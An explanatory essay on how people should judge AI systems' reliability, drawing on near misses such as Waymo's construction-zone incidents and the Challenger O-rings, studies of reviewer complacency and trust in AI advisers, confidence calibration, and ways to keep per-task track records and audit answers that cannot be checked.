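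California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) recently had to decide how to count some near misses involving Waymo's robotaxis. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after its cars tried to drive through construction sites, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three Waymo cars later entered a closed construction area near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic.

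Waymo said the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions. In a crash record, those trips would look like any other successful trips. The DMV nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling them an imminent hazard. The ban seems reasonable, because construction workers could have been in the way and the problem had returned after an attempted fix.

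Near misses can also supply a number. Suppose an AI agent has completed 500 jobs without losing any data, but on 20 of them it tried to delete the wrong folder and the folder happened to be locked. If about one folder in ten is unlocked, the chance of a loss on each job is roughly:

20/500 × 1/10 = 0.4%

By that estimate, the company should have expected two losses in 500 jobs and was somewhat lucky to have none. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6%, but it would have given the same bound if the agent had never gone near the wrong folder.

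### *Challenger*

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint without being damaged by hot gas.

Engineers had found such damage as early as the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The flight had returned safely, so they studied the damage and decided that the joint could tolerate it. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, again found reasons to accept similar or worse damage on later flights. After a launch at 53°F (12°C) in January 1985, engineers found that hot gas had got past the first O-ring in two joints. That summer NASA made the O-ring problem a formal bar to launching, then waived the bar for every flight up to and including *Challenger*'s.

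*Challenger*'s launch was forecast to be much colder than any earlier one. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged their evidence, and after a private discussion Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers and approved the launch. It was 36°F (2°C) when the shuttle took off.

The engineers' evidence looked weak partly because the discussion concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, which had occurred in both cold and warm weather. The comparison left out flights without damage. Of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters could be examined, seven had damage or escaping gas at the O-ring joints, and those seven included all four of the coldest flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four being among the seven would have been about 1 in 250.

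Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, reported in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986) that engineers tended to put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Feynman also objected to the claim that, because gas had burned only a third of the way through an O-ring, the ring had a safety factor of three. The gas should not have burned it at all, so the damage was a sign that the engineers did not understand the joint.

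The 24 earlier flights had all returned safely, but this did very little to settle the disagreement. The 95% upper bound on the loss rate was still 11.7%. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% under the engineers' estimate and almost 100% under the managers', so the record favoured the managers by a factor of only 1.27. The programme's full record is much more informative, with two losses in 135 flights by its end in 2011, or about 1 in 68. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of at least two losses would have been about one in a million.

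*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how NASA came to accept unexpected damage to the shuttle, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Each time a flight returned with such damage, engineers analysed it under the official procedures and widened the range of damage they would accept on the next flight. On her account, people mostly followed the rules and believed that they were acting safely, so looking for a reckless manager would miss the main cause.

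Others put more emphasis on pressure and power. The presidential commission criticised NASA for keeping the engineers' objections from senior officials, and found that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer. Charles Perrow, who also studied accidents in complex systems, argued in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan's account gave too much weight to culture and too little to managers' power to overrule engineers. Not everyone had come to see the damage as normal, either. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his company in writing six months before the launch that the joint could cause deaths.

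Vaughan's account explains the four years of accepted damage better than it explains the evening before the launch, when engineers objected and managers overruled them. But the safe flights mattered that evening too, because they helped put the burden of proof on the engineers who wanted to delay it.

NASA later became used to another kind of damage. Pieces of insulating foam often broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch, but shuttles kept returning safely. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged *Columbia*'s wing, and the shuttle broke up during re-entry, killing its crew of seven.

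### Losing practice at noticing failure

A clean record means little if the person watching the system has stopped noticing its failures. This becomes more likely as the system improves. A reviewer who checks 50 AI answers a day encounters about five errors if the system is wrong 10% of the time. If it is wrong once in a thousand answers, she encounters about one error a month, so she gets little practice at spotting errors and has little reason to expect one.

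Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this kind of monitoring in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. People in a simple flight simulator steered and managed fuel while an automatic system dealt with engine faults, and they had to step in whenever it missed one. They caught only about a third of the misses when the system's reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it kept switching between high and low. People with no other tasks monitored the system well, so competing work was part of the problem.

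A system with constant but rather low reliability produced about as much complacency as one with constant high reliability, which suggests that predictability matters as well as reliability. In a 2007 study, Bailey and Scerbo used more reliable systems and found that people monitored them less well as reliability increased from 87% to 98%. Similarly, IIHS says that supervising a car that steers itself is monotonous and tires drivers' attention, and that many drivers trust these cars too much.

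People are also more likely to miss targets that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in pictures that resembled airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

A more reliable system can still be the better choice even when its reviewer is less attentive. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers and its reviewer misses 10% of them, so ten get through. A better system makes only ten errors in 1,000 answers, but the reviewer has become less attentive and misses half of them, so five get through. Only one would have got through if she had stayed as attentive as before.

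Planting failures can keep reviewers in practice and measure how well they are doing. Some airports add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags and tell the screener straight afterwards whether she spotted them. An office could add 20 false statements to the 1,000 AI-written summaries that a reviewer checks each month, and remove any she misses before the summaries go out. If she catches 12 of the 20, she is probably catching about 60% of the real errors, with a standard error of 11 percentage points.

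That figure also corrects the rule of three. If she finds no real errors in 1,000 summaries, the upper bound on the system's error rate is not 3/1,000 but:

3 / (1,000 × 0.6) = 0.5%

The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as the real ones, or the 60% will be too high. The reviewer should know that errors are sometimes planted but not which summaries contain them. The office also has to keep the planted errors out of the AI system's record, or people will distrust the system for mistakes it didn't make.

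## Learning how often an AI system is right

Most people who use a chatbot regularly have seen it make mistakes, but they can estimate from experience how often it is right only if they know which of its answers were wrong. In several experiments from 2026, people learned fairly quickly when someone told them the right answers, and hardly at all when nobody did.

### Advisers that were always right or always wrong

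In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students 30 hard two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and asked how sure they were of each answer. The students got only about half the questions right.

Each student then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", a language model like those behind ChatGPT. The researchers had told it which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The table shows how often students then switched to its answer.

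| Experiment | Student's view before the fifth conversation | Feedback after each conversation | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Sure, and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | Sure, and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |

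With feedback, students followed an adviser with a good record much more often than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the rates were 38% for the good adviser and 48% for the bad one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The third experiment is the best evidence that feedback caused students to favor the better adviser, because Jones and colleagues randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not.

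Even with feedback, students did not fully learn how often an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, 61% of students followed an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four. Students as unsure of their answers as these were would have switched about 40% of the time by chance.

An adviser's good record could also mislead students. In the third experiment, the adviser's last answer was always wrong, and students had been 95% sure of the right answer. After the adviser had given four correct answers, two-thirds of the students gave up the right answer. Four successes are weak evidence, but deferring to the adviser wasn't foolish, because when these students were at least 90% sure of an answer, they were wrong 45% of the time.

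Students without feedback noticed some of the false claims. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, an adviser that disagreed with them persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But resisting a false claim didn't make them warier of the adviser in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found no overall learning in an experiment where people received short AI recommendations and no feedback.

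### Human and AI advisers

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared a language model with human advisers. They recruited adults online, and 263 of them received advice, either from OpenAI's GPT-5 or from another participant who had to argue for an assigned answer. All of them got feedback. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of the people who talked to GPT-5 realised it was an AI.

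Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. In the first conversation, before either had a record, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human. By the last conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90% of people, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, which was not a significant difference.

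Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is "lost rather than gained". Most of their results fit this, but one analysis suggests that trust can still rise a little. When they compared first and last conversations in which the AI was equally likely to be arguing for the truth, a perfect record seemed to raise the AI's success from 74% to 90%.

The human advisers were also at a disadvantage. Many knew little about the questions, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. They may have gained little from being right because their explanations were poor.

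These experiments don't show how often people follow a chatbot in ordinary use. The advisers were wrong on purpose, the questions had only two possible answers, and nobody earned anything for accuracy. Each person had five short conversations in one sitting. Real users also have to learn finer differences than always right versus never right, and five conversations aren't enough to reliably tell a system that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 95% of the time.

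### Algorithm aversion

Older research found that people gave up on machines too easily. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five studies with 2,367 participants in all. In the first, participants predicted how well business students had done on their course. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts beside the true results in 15 practice cases. Everyone then chose whether to base their cash bonus on their own forecasts or the model's.

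The model was more accurate than people in every study. But in the four studies that made the comparison, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was generally true even of people who had watched it beat the human forecaster. Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it, but seeing their own, larger errors had little effect on their confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion.

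The findings with language models differ from this less than they first seem to. Dietvorst's participants also started out more confident in the statistical model than in themselves, and lost that confidence when they saw it make mistakes. In Jones's fourth experiment, a mixed record also hurt the AI much more than it hurt human advisers. But most of those who had seen the statistical model err bet on the human, whereas a language model that had been wrong half the time still persuaded 55% of people, slightly more than a human adviser who had always been right.

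One possible reason is that a statistical model only supplies a number, while a language model can argue for its answer. In Jones's third experiment, conversations changed 42% of students' final answers, compared with 17% for one-line hints. Another difference is that Dietvorst's participants had to choose between the model and a person before they saw the forecasts they were betting on, while Jones's participants heard the adviser's answer before deciding whether to accept it.

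*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people reacted more mildly to errors. In it, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

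That chance is worth 45 cents with a tool that works nine times in ten and 25 cents with one that works five times in ten. Bids therefore fell by much less than the tool's record justified. The people who had seen one failure also bid well below 45 cents. This looks like undertrust, but they had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have doubted that they could do it well.

### Learning what an AI's confidence means

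Some AI systems give a confidence figure with each answer. A user can benefit from these figures even if every one is too high, provided she learns what they mean. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn this.

The 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right, found out immediately, and repeated this 50 times. Each colour had the same number of dots, so people could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its pattern of confidence differed between groups.

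| AI's pattern | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | People's accuracy, first 10 rounds | People's accuracy, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People who had the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten. They had learned to discount its confidence and ended up about as accurate as people with the standard AI.

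The reversed pattern, in which high confidence signalled an error, was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they were right no more than 60% of the time in the last 20 rounds. Among people given the reversed pattern, 44% were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Some of them may have been unlucky, since someone whose true accuracy is 70% has a 23% chance of scoring that low in 20 rounds. By the end, the typical non-learner was ignoring the AI's confidence rather than treating high confidence as a sign of error.

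### Updating baseline trust and sensitivity

The simple learning rule has one belief about a system, whatever confidence the system reports. Li and Steyvers replace it with a curve that converts the AI's confidence into the user's belief:

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c))

The confidence the AI reports is c, and the probability the user gives to its answer being right is v. The equation converts both to log-odds, which are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The user's baseline trust, b, raises or lowers her belief at every level of confidence. Her sensitivity, w, sets how much her belief changes with the AI's confidence. If b is 0 and w is 1, v equals c. If w is negative, she trusts the AI less when it is more confident.

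After each answer, the user compares the outcome (again 1 or 0) with her belief, and adjusts both numbers:

new b = b + rate × (outcome − v)

new w = w + rate × (outcome − v) × ln(c / (1 − c))

Li and Steyvers estimate that people began with an average b of 0.60 and w of 0.69. Suppose a user with these values learns at a rate of 0.18, and the AI gives a wrong answer with 90% confidence.

1. The log-odds of 90% are ln 9 = 2.197.
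2. Her belief in log-odds is 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.197 = 2.116, which is a probability of 89%.
3. The answer is wrong, so the error in her belief is 0 − 0.892 = −0.892.
4. Her baseline trust falls to 0.60 − 0.18 × 0.892 = 0.439.
5. Her sensitivity falls to 0.69 − 0.18 × 0.892 × 2.197 = 0.337.
6. The next time the AI reports 90%, her belief in log-odds is 0.439 + 0.337 × 2.197 = 1.179, or about 76%.

If the answer had been right, her belief at 90% would have risen only from 89% to 90%. As in the simple rule, the surprising outcome changes her belief more.

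The failure also changes how she interprets other confidence levels. When the AI reports 50% confidence, her belief that it is right falls from 65% to 61%. When it reports 10%, her belief rises from 29% to 43%, because she now gives less weight to the AI's reported confidence, whether high or low. A confident mistake can therefore make a user less suspicious of low-confidence answers. Seeing more cases can correct this, as long as some of them have low confidence.

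The rate of 0.18 is only an illustration, taken from the middle of the range that Li and Steyvers assumed before fitting their model. The rates they estimated varied widely. With the overconfident AI, people adjusted their baseline trust at a rate of 0.46 after wrong answers and 0.29 after right ones. By the last round, their average b had fallen to −1.9 and their w had risen to about 2.8. At those values, a user who sees the AI report 60% confidence gives its answer a 32% chance of being right, and one who sees 90% is almost certain the answer is right.

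The model's predictions matched 75% of people's individual decisions. But the task was unusually good for learning, because people got immediate feedback every time and the confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Someone who knew the pattern in advance could have been right 97% of the time. A real system's confidence may be much less informative, and its users may never see many of the outcomes.

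### Stated beliefs that don't move

Averages can hide people who don't seem to learn at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI system for ten rounds each of grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In every round, they decided whether to use the AI's answer, found out whether it was right, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right in future. They left this estimate unchanged in 67.3% of the 7,200 rounds.

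To judge how much beliefs should change, Biswas and colleagues used a standard formula that treats the starting belief as if it came from a number of earlier cases, S:

new belief = (S × starting belief + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

If a user starts out believing that an AI system is right 80% of the time, and gives that belief as much weight as 10 observations, one success should raise her estimate to 82% and one failure should lower it to 73%.

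On average, people moved their stated beliefs about half as far as the formula required. In the rounds when they did change them, they moved 95% as far as required. Many people may therefore keep the same stated belief for several rounds and then change it by about the right amount. That doesn't mean they update well, though, because the 95% excludes every round in which they should have changed their belief and didn't.

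People can learn from an outcome without changing the estimate they report. Someone who rounds to the nearest 10% will report 80% both before and after a success, even if her belief has risen to 82%. Rounding is a less convincing explanation for the people whose reports never changed in 30 rounds. Their feedback was as surprising as everyone else's, but their final beliefs were an average of 30 percentage points from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21 points for the others. Neither knowledge of AI nor enjoyment of hard thinking predicted whose beliefs would stay the same throughout a task, so a manager can't assume that her most technically minded staff will notice when a tool gets worse.

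### Keeping a track record by task type

Users who revise their estimate of an AI system's accuracy may still apply the new estimate to too many kinds of task. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI system that was good at one kind of task to be good at others, even after seeing evidence against this. The mistake matters more with language models, which can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard.

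Lee and See described this problem in 2004, when most research on trust in machines was about automation such as autopilots and industrial controllers. They used the term "functional specificity" for how well a person distinguishes between a system's functions and modes when deciding how much to trust it. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't have a fixed list of modes as an autopilot does, so its users have to make their own.

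A lawyer who uses one AI system for several jobs could keep a record as follows.

1. List three to five task types. Two jobs belong together if the system is likely to fail at them for the same reasons. With 20 types, 100 checks would give her only five cases of each.
2. Decide what counts as an error in each type. For a contract summary, it might be any missing or false statement that would change her advice.
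3. Choose cases at random, including answers that look fine, and write down the probability that each is right before checking it.
4. Check each answer against a source other than the AI system, such as the contract or a legal database.
5. Record the date, the task type, the system's version, any confidence it reported and whether it was right. The version matters because an update can make old results a poor guide.
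6. Work out the share right for each type, with a range, and decide how to handle the next answer of that type.

After 100 checks, her record might look like this.

| Task type | Checked | Right | Share right | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract summaries | 40 | 38 | 95% | 83% to 99% |
| Filing deadlines | 40 | 30 | 75% | 60% to 86% |
| Case citations | 20 | 11 | 55% | 34% to 74% |

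The system was right 79% of the time overall, but much more often on summaries and much less often on citations. The overall figure would fall if she asked for more citations next month, even if the system stayed the same. The ranges for deadlines and citations overlap, so she can't yet be sure which is worse, but she has enough evidence to justify checking every citation.

When a task type is new, the share of correct answers is a poor estimate of how often the system is right, because one success puts it at 100%. A user can instead use the formula from Biswas and colleagues. If she starts at 80% and counts that as ten cases, two correct answers raise her estimate to 83%. After 20 cases in total, 11 of them right, the estimate is 63%, and her own data count for twice as much as her starting guess. The estimate changes after every case, unlike a belief she keeps in her head.

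She may notice that most of the wrong deadlines involved public holidays and want to treat those as a separate category. That is sensible, but in searching through ten errors she could easily find a pattern that is only chance. She should test the category on new cases before she relies on the system for the other deadlines.

If the system reports its confidence, she can group the answers within each type by confidence and compare the share of correct answers in each group. This would expose an overconfident system or a reversed pattern like the one that 44% of people failed to learn from experience.

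The last step is to use the record to set rules before the next answer arrives. In Jones's first experiment, students who had seen the adviser fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet most of them still followed it. The lawyer could decide to spot-check summaries, recalculate every deadline and look up every citation. When a summary contradicts something she is sure of, she should read the clause in the contract, because she can't tell from a 95% record whether she or the summary is wrong.

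## Judging AI answers that cannot be checked

The lawyer can build a record because she can check answers against contracts and a legal database. Someone who asks a chatbot to translate a letter into a language they can't read has nothing to check the translation against, and they may never learn how the letter came across. They have to go by how polished the answer looks, how quickly it came, how sure it sounds and how the chatbot explains it.

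Such a cue helps only if it is more common among right answers than among wrong ones. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and its writing is polished in 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. The chance that a polished answer is right is:

(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.90) = 0.81

The polish has raised the chance that the answer is right by about one percentage point. A quotation that the user can find in the original document would be a better cue. If 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones include such a quotation, an answer that includes one has a 97% chance of being right.

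### Speed and reputation

People treat a quick answer as a confident one. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments with 52 to 113 people in each analysis. In the first, participants watched another person and a robot decide which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they rated how confident the person or robot seemed, from 0 to 100. They gave faster choices higher ratings, and speed affected their ratings of the robot slightly more than those of the person.

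People tend to hesitate when they are unsure, so speed is a reasonable cue when judging a person's answer. A computer's speed, though, may depend on its hardware or on how many people are using it.

Participants also thought the robot was more confident than the person, by 54 to 46, although the same statistical rules generated both sets of choices. The difference persisted when the researchers removed the pictures and described the robot as "a computer algorithm". It was smaller in a quiz about the populations of countries, and there was no overall difference when the task was to name the emotion on a face. People probably expect machines to be better at spotting patterns than at reading faces.

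The last experiment tested this explanation. Participants first watched one algorithm get 79% of its choices right and another get 54%. Both algorithms then got about 65% right, but participants still rated the first as slightly more confident, by 59 to 55. A tool's past accuracy can therefore affect how confident people think it is, even after its accuracy has fallen.

In another experiment, participants made a choice and then received advice. When the advice disagreed with their choice, the odds that they changed their minds were about four times as high if the advice came from an algorithm. The choices were simple and involved no text, so the results may not fully apply to chatbots, whose wording gives people much more information to judge by.

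### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A person who can't check an answer can still decline to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether access to AI makes people less willing to decline. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon. The researchers chose questions that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

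In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The tool had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers ran the experiment again with wrong answers saved from the model. This time, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, and those who had access to it declined 3%.

In the other three experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

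| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the unpaid groups, people were right on 27.5% of questions without AI and 9.2% with it. Some of them must have given up an answer they knew or could have guessed, because adding wrong answers only where they had none would have left the number of right answers unchanged.

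Payment weakened the effect. In the second experiment, it reduced the number of questions on which people asked for advice from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six. People with AI got more answers right in all three experiments, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without it, and this cost them money. Under the payment rule, the average person in the third experiment would have lost about 3 cents over six questions without AI and 36 cents with it.

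The second experiment also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment, their average rating was 30, and they got 28% right. With AI, their average rating was 76, and they got 10% right. If the ratings can be read as percentages, access to AI increased overconfidence from about 2 points to about 66.

### What the choice of questions shows

That 66-point gap depends on which questions the researchers chose. If they had chosen questions that the AI got right three-quarters of the time, people who followed it with 76% confidence would have been well calibrated. Gigerenzer made the same complaint about general-knowledge quizzes.

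The experiments therefore don't show how often AI is wrong, or that using it usually makes people less accurate. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the six questions on three stronger models, including GPT-5.5, the models were often right on five of them.

The choice of questions makes it clear that people became more confident without getting better answers. Little in the AI's wrong answers seems to have made them suspicious. In ordinary use, wrong answers would be mixed in with many right ones, and there is no obvious reason they would be easier to spot.

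The participants didn't know that the AI was usually wrong, which weakens Marcoccia and colleagues' further argument that its errors rule out sensible delegation to a reliable tool. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so anyone who thought the AI was right more often than that should have used its answer every time. In the unpaid groups, a wrong answer carried no penalty. The participants' mistake may have been overestimating the AI's accuracy on this kind of question, with no feedback to correct them.

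Capraro told IBM Think that the participants' behaviour looked like "outsourcing the judgment altogether", whereas people usually move only partway towards a human adviser's opinion. His experiments had no human adviser, so they can't show how people would have treated the same wrong answers from a person. They also didn't test safeguards such as source links or uncertainty labels. The paper had not yet been peer-reviewed at the time of the interview.

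### Judging one's own work with AI

People who use AI on a mix of questions also struggle to judge how well they did. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people worked on 20 logic problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each problem and were not told whether their answers were correct.

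Participants using AI got an average of 13.0 out of 20 problems right, compared with 9.5 in an earlier study of people without AI, but thought they had got 16.5 right. They had predicted 16.0 before starting, so their estimate became slightly less accurate after they worked through the problems. Their confidence in individual answers was only slightly higher when they were right, averaging 82 out of 100, than when they were wrong, averaging 77.

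Much of this overestimation may have come from overrating ChatGPT. On average, participants guessed that it would have got nearly 18 problems right by itself, but it averaged 13.65. A few people must have entered impossible scores above 20, which inflated the average guess. Someone who copies most of her answers from a tool she thinks is excellent will naturally think her own score is excellent too.

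People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was only 0.21, but it does not support the idea that technical knowledge alone makes people better judges of their results.

Fernandes and colleagues report the same pattern in a second study, with 452 people, which included a group without AI and offered money for accurate self-assessment. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes the work, which has since appeared in a psychology journal.

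AI use doesn't always lead people to overestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test, and on average they guessed too low whether or not they had worked with AI. The average guess was 0.53 questions too low among those who had used AI without extra support and 0.93 too low among those who had not used it. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. These results may differ from the Aalto results partly because people were predicting their scores on a later test, not estimating how many answers they had just got right.

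### Explanations and probabilities

An explanation meant to help people judge an AI's answer can make them more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 students visual puzzles with a missing panel to work out. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer after each step.

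| Stage | Share right | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Two other experiments had similar results. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how a language model would respond to altered questions. The model's explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61% to 63%. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions but did not meaningfully improve average accuracy or calibration.

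Cohen and colleagues compared AI explanations with probabilities alone. A hundred students, 20 in each group, solved ten visual puzzles. The groups given AI answers saw six right ones and four wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, students who saw a written explanation rejected its answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the probability the AI gave to each option.

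The case for showing probabilities rests on a difference between 13 recoveries out of 80 and 30 out of 80, with only 20 people in each group. The difference across the four kinds of AI support was not statistically significant (p = .055). The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI systems, so their wrong answers may not have been equally easy to catch. Overall accuracy was between 53.5% and 60.5% in the four groups with AI, and copying every AI answer would have scored 60%.

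The order reversed on LSAT questions, where another 80 students saw answers from ChatGPT-5 that were again right six times in ten. Students who saw its explanations corrected 47.5% of its errors, compared with 35.0% for those who saw probabilities. They also got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 47.0%, a statistically significant difference.

One likely reason is that a student can compare a written argument with the written question line by line, while a verbal account of a visual puzzle is harder to match to the picture. The probabilities were also worse on the LSAT, where ChatGPT-5 often assigned high probabilities to its wrong answers. The experiments can't separate these causes, but they suggest that whether the reader can check something in an explanation matters more than whether it is clear or persuasive. Even the students given the best explanations left more than half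 of the AI's errors uncorrected.

### Results on similar cases

When an AI answer can't be checked, the outcomes of earlier answers may still be available, and those from similar cases are the most useful. In Wang's experiment with 272 people, results from similar past cases helped, but overall accuracy figures did not.

The visual puzzles show how an overall accuracy figure can mislead. Cohen and colleagues told the 27 students that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. That was a rough average of two systems, one right on 87.9% of its test puzzles and the other on 62.5%. The figure was inaccurate for both systems, and it didn't show which puzzles each was likely to get wrong.

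An AI's overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how often it is right when a user disagrees with it. The students had to decide whom to believe in the 206 cases where their first answer differed from the AI's, and the published percentages imply that the AI was right in only about 52% of them.

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system that made the right decision in 90% of 1,000 past cases. Today's applicant is self-employed and has income from abroad. The system made the right decision for 14 of the 25 past applicants like this, or 56%, with a standard error of ten percentage points. This estimate is rough, but it is low enough to justify sending the case to a person.

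For this to work, the office has to know the true outcomes of the past cases. It also has to group cases by what makes the system fail, as the lawyer did with her task types. For example, it may need to group applicants by whether they have foreign income, but not by age. If the office finds no similar cases, it has no track record for this applicant, and the 90% figure is not a substitute for one.

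### Confidence figures that match results

When readers cannot check an answer, they can also use the confidence figure beside it in place of an outcome, provided that somebody has compared such figures with results. If the system reported 95% confidence on 60 checked answers and 45 were right, the display should show 75% for the next answer of that kind.

In Li and Steyvers's experiment, the participants who learned to discount an overconfident AI found out immediately whether each answer was right. People who never see outcomes can't learn this way, so someone else has to correct the AI's confidence figures before users see them. Each correction applies only to the kind of question and the version of the system it was based on. Colombatto and Fleming note that some models even become more confident as a task gets harder, the opposite of what people expect.

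Confidence figures must be calibrated, but they must also differ between right and wrong answers (discrimination), or they can't help a user choose which answers to question. When they do differ, a fixed rule may use them better than people do. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate answers to the visual puzzles would have been under a rule that used the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5%. They calculated this afterwards from the same students' responses, so the rule still needs a test on new people and puzzles.

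Even with good figures, some high-confidence answers will be wrong, and the display gives no sign of which ones.

### Checking a sample independently

Checking a random sample of accepted answers reveals the error rate even when users never learn the outcomes. The checker must be able to find the correct answer independently. For a translated letter, the checker must read both languages.

The checker should write down her own answer before seeing the AI's. In the film experiments, people who saw a wrong suggestion missed questions they could have answered correctly, and a checker who sees the AI's answer first could make the same mistake.

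Checkers make mistakes too. For yes-or-no questions, if the checker's errors are unrelated to the AI's, a simple formula allows for them:

AI's error rate = (share of disagreements − checker's error rate) / (1 − 2 × checker's error rate)

If the AI and the checker disagree on 14% of the sample and the checker is wrong 5% of the time, the AI's error rate is 0.09 / 0.90, or 10%.

The formula fails when the AI and the checker make the same mistakes. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10% of questions, and the checker makes the same mistake on half of those and no other mistakes. They will disagree on 5% of the sample, and the formula will give the AI an error rate of zero.

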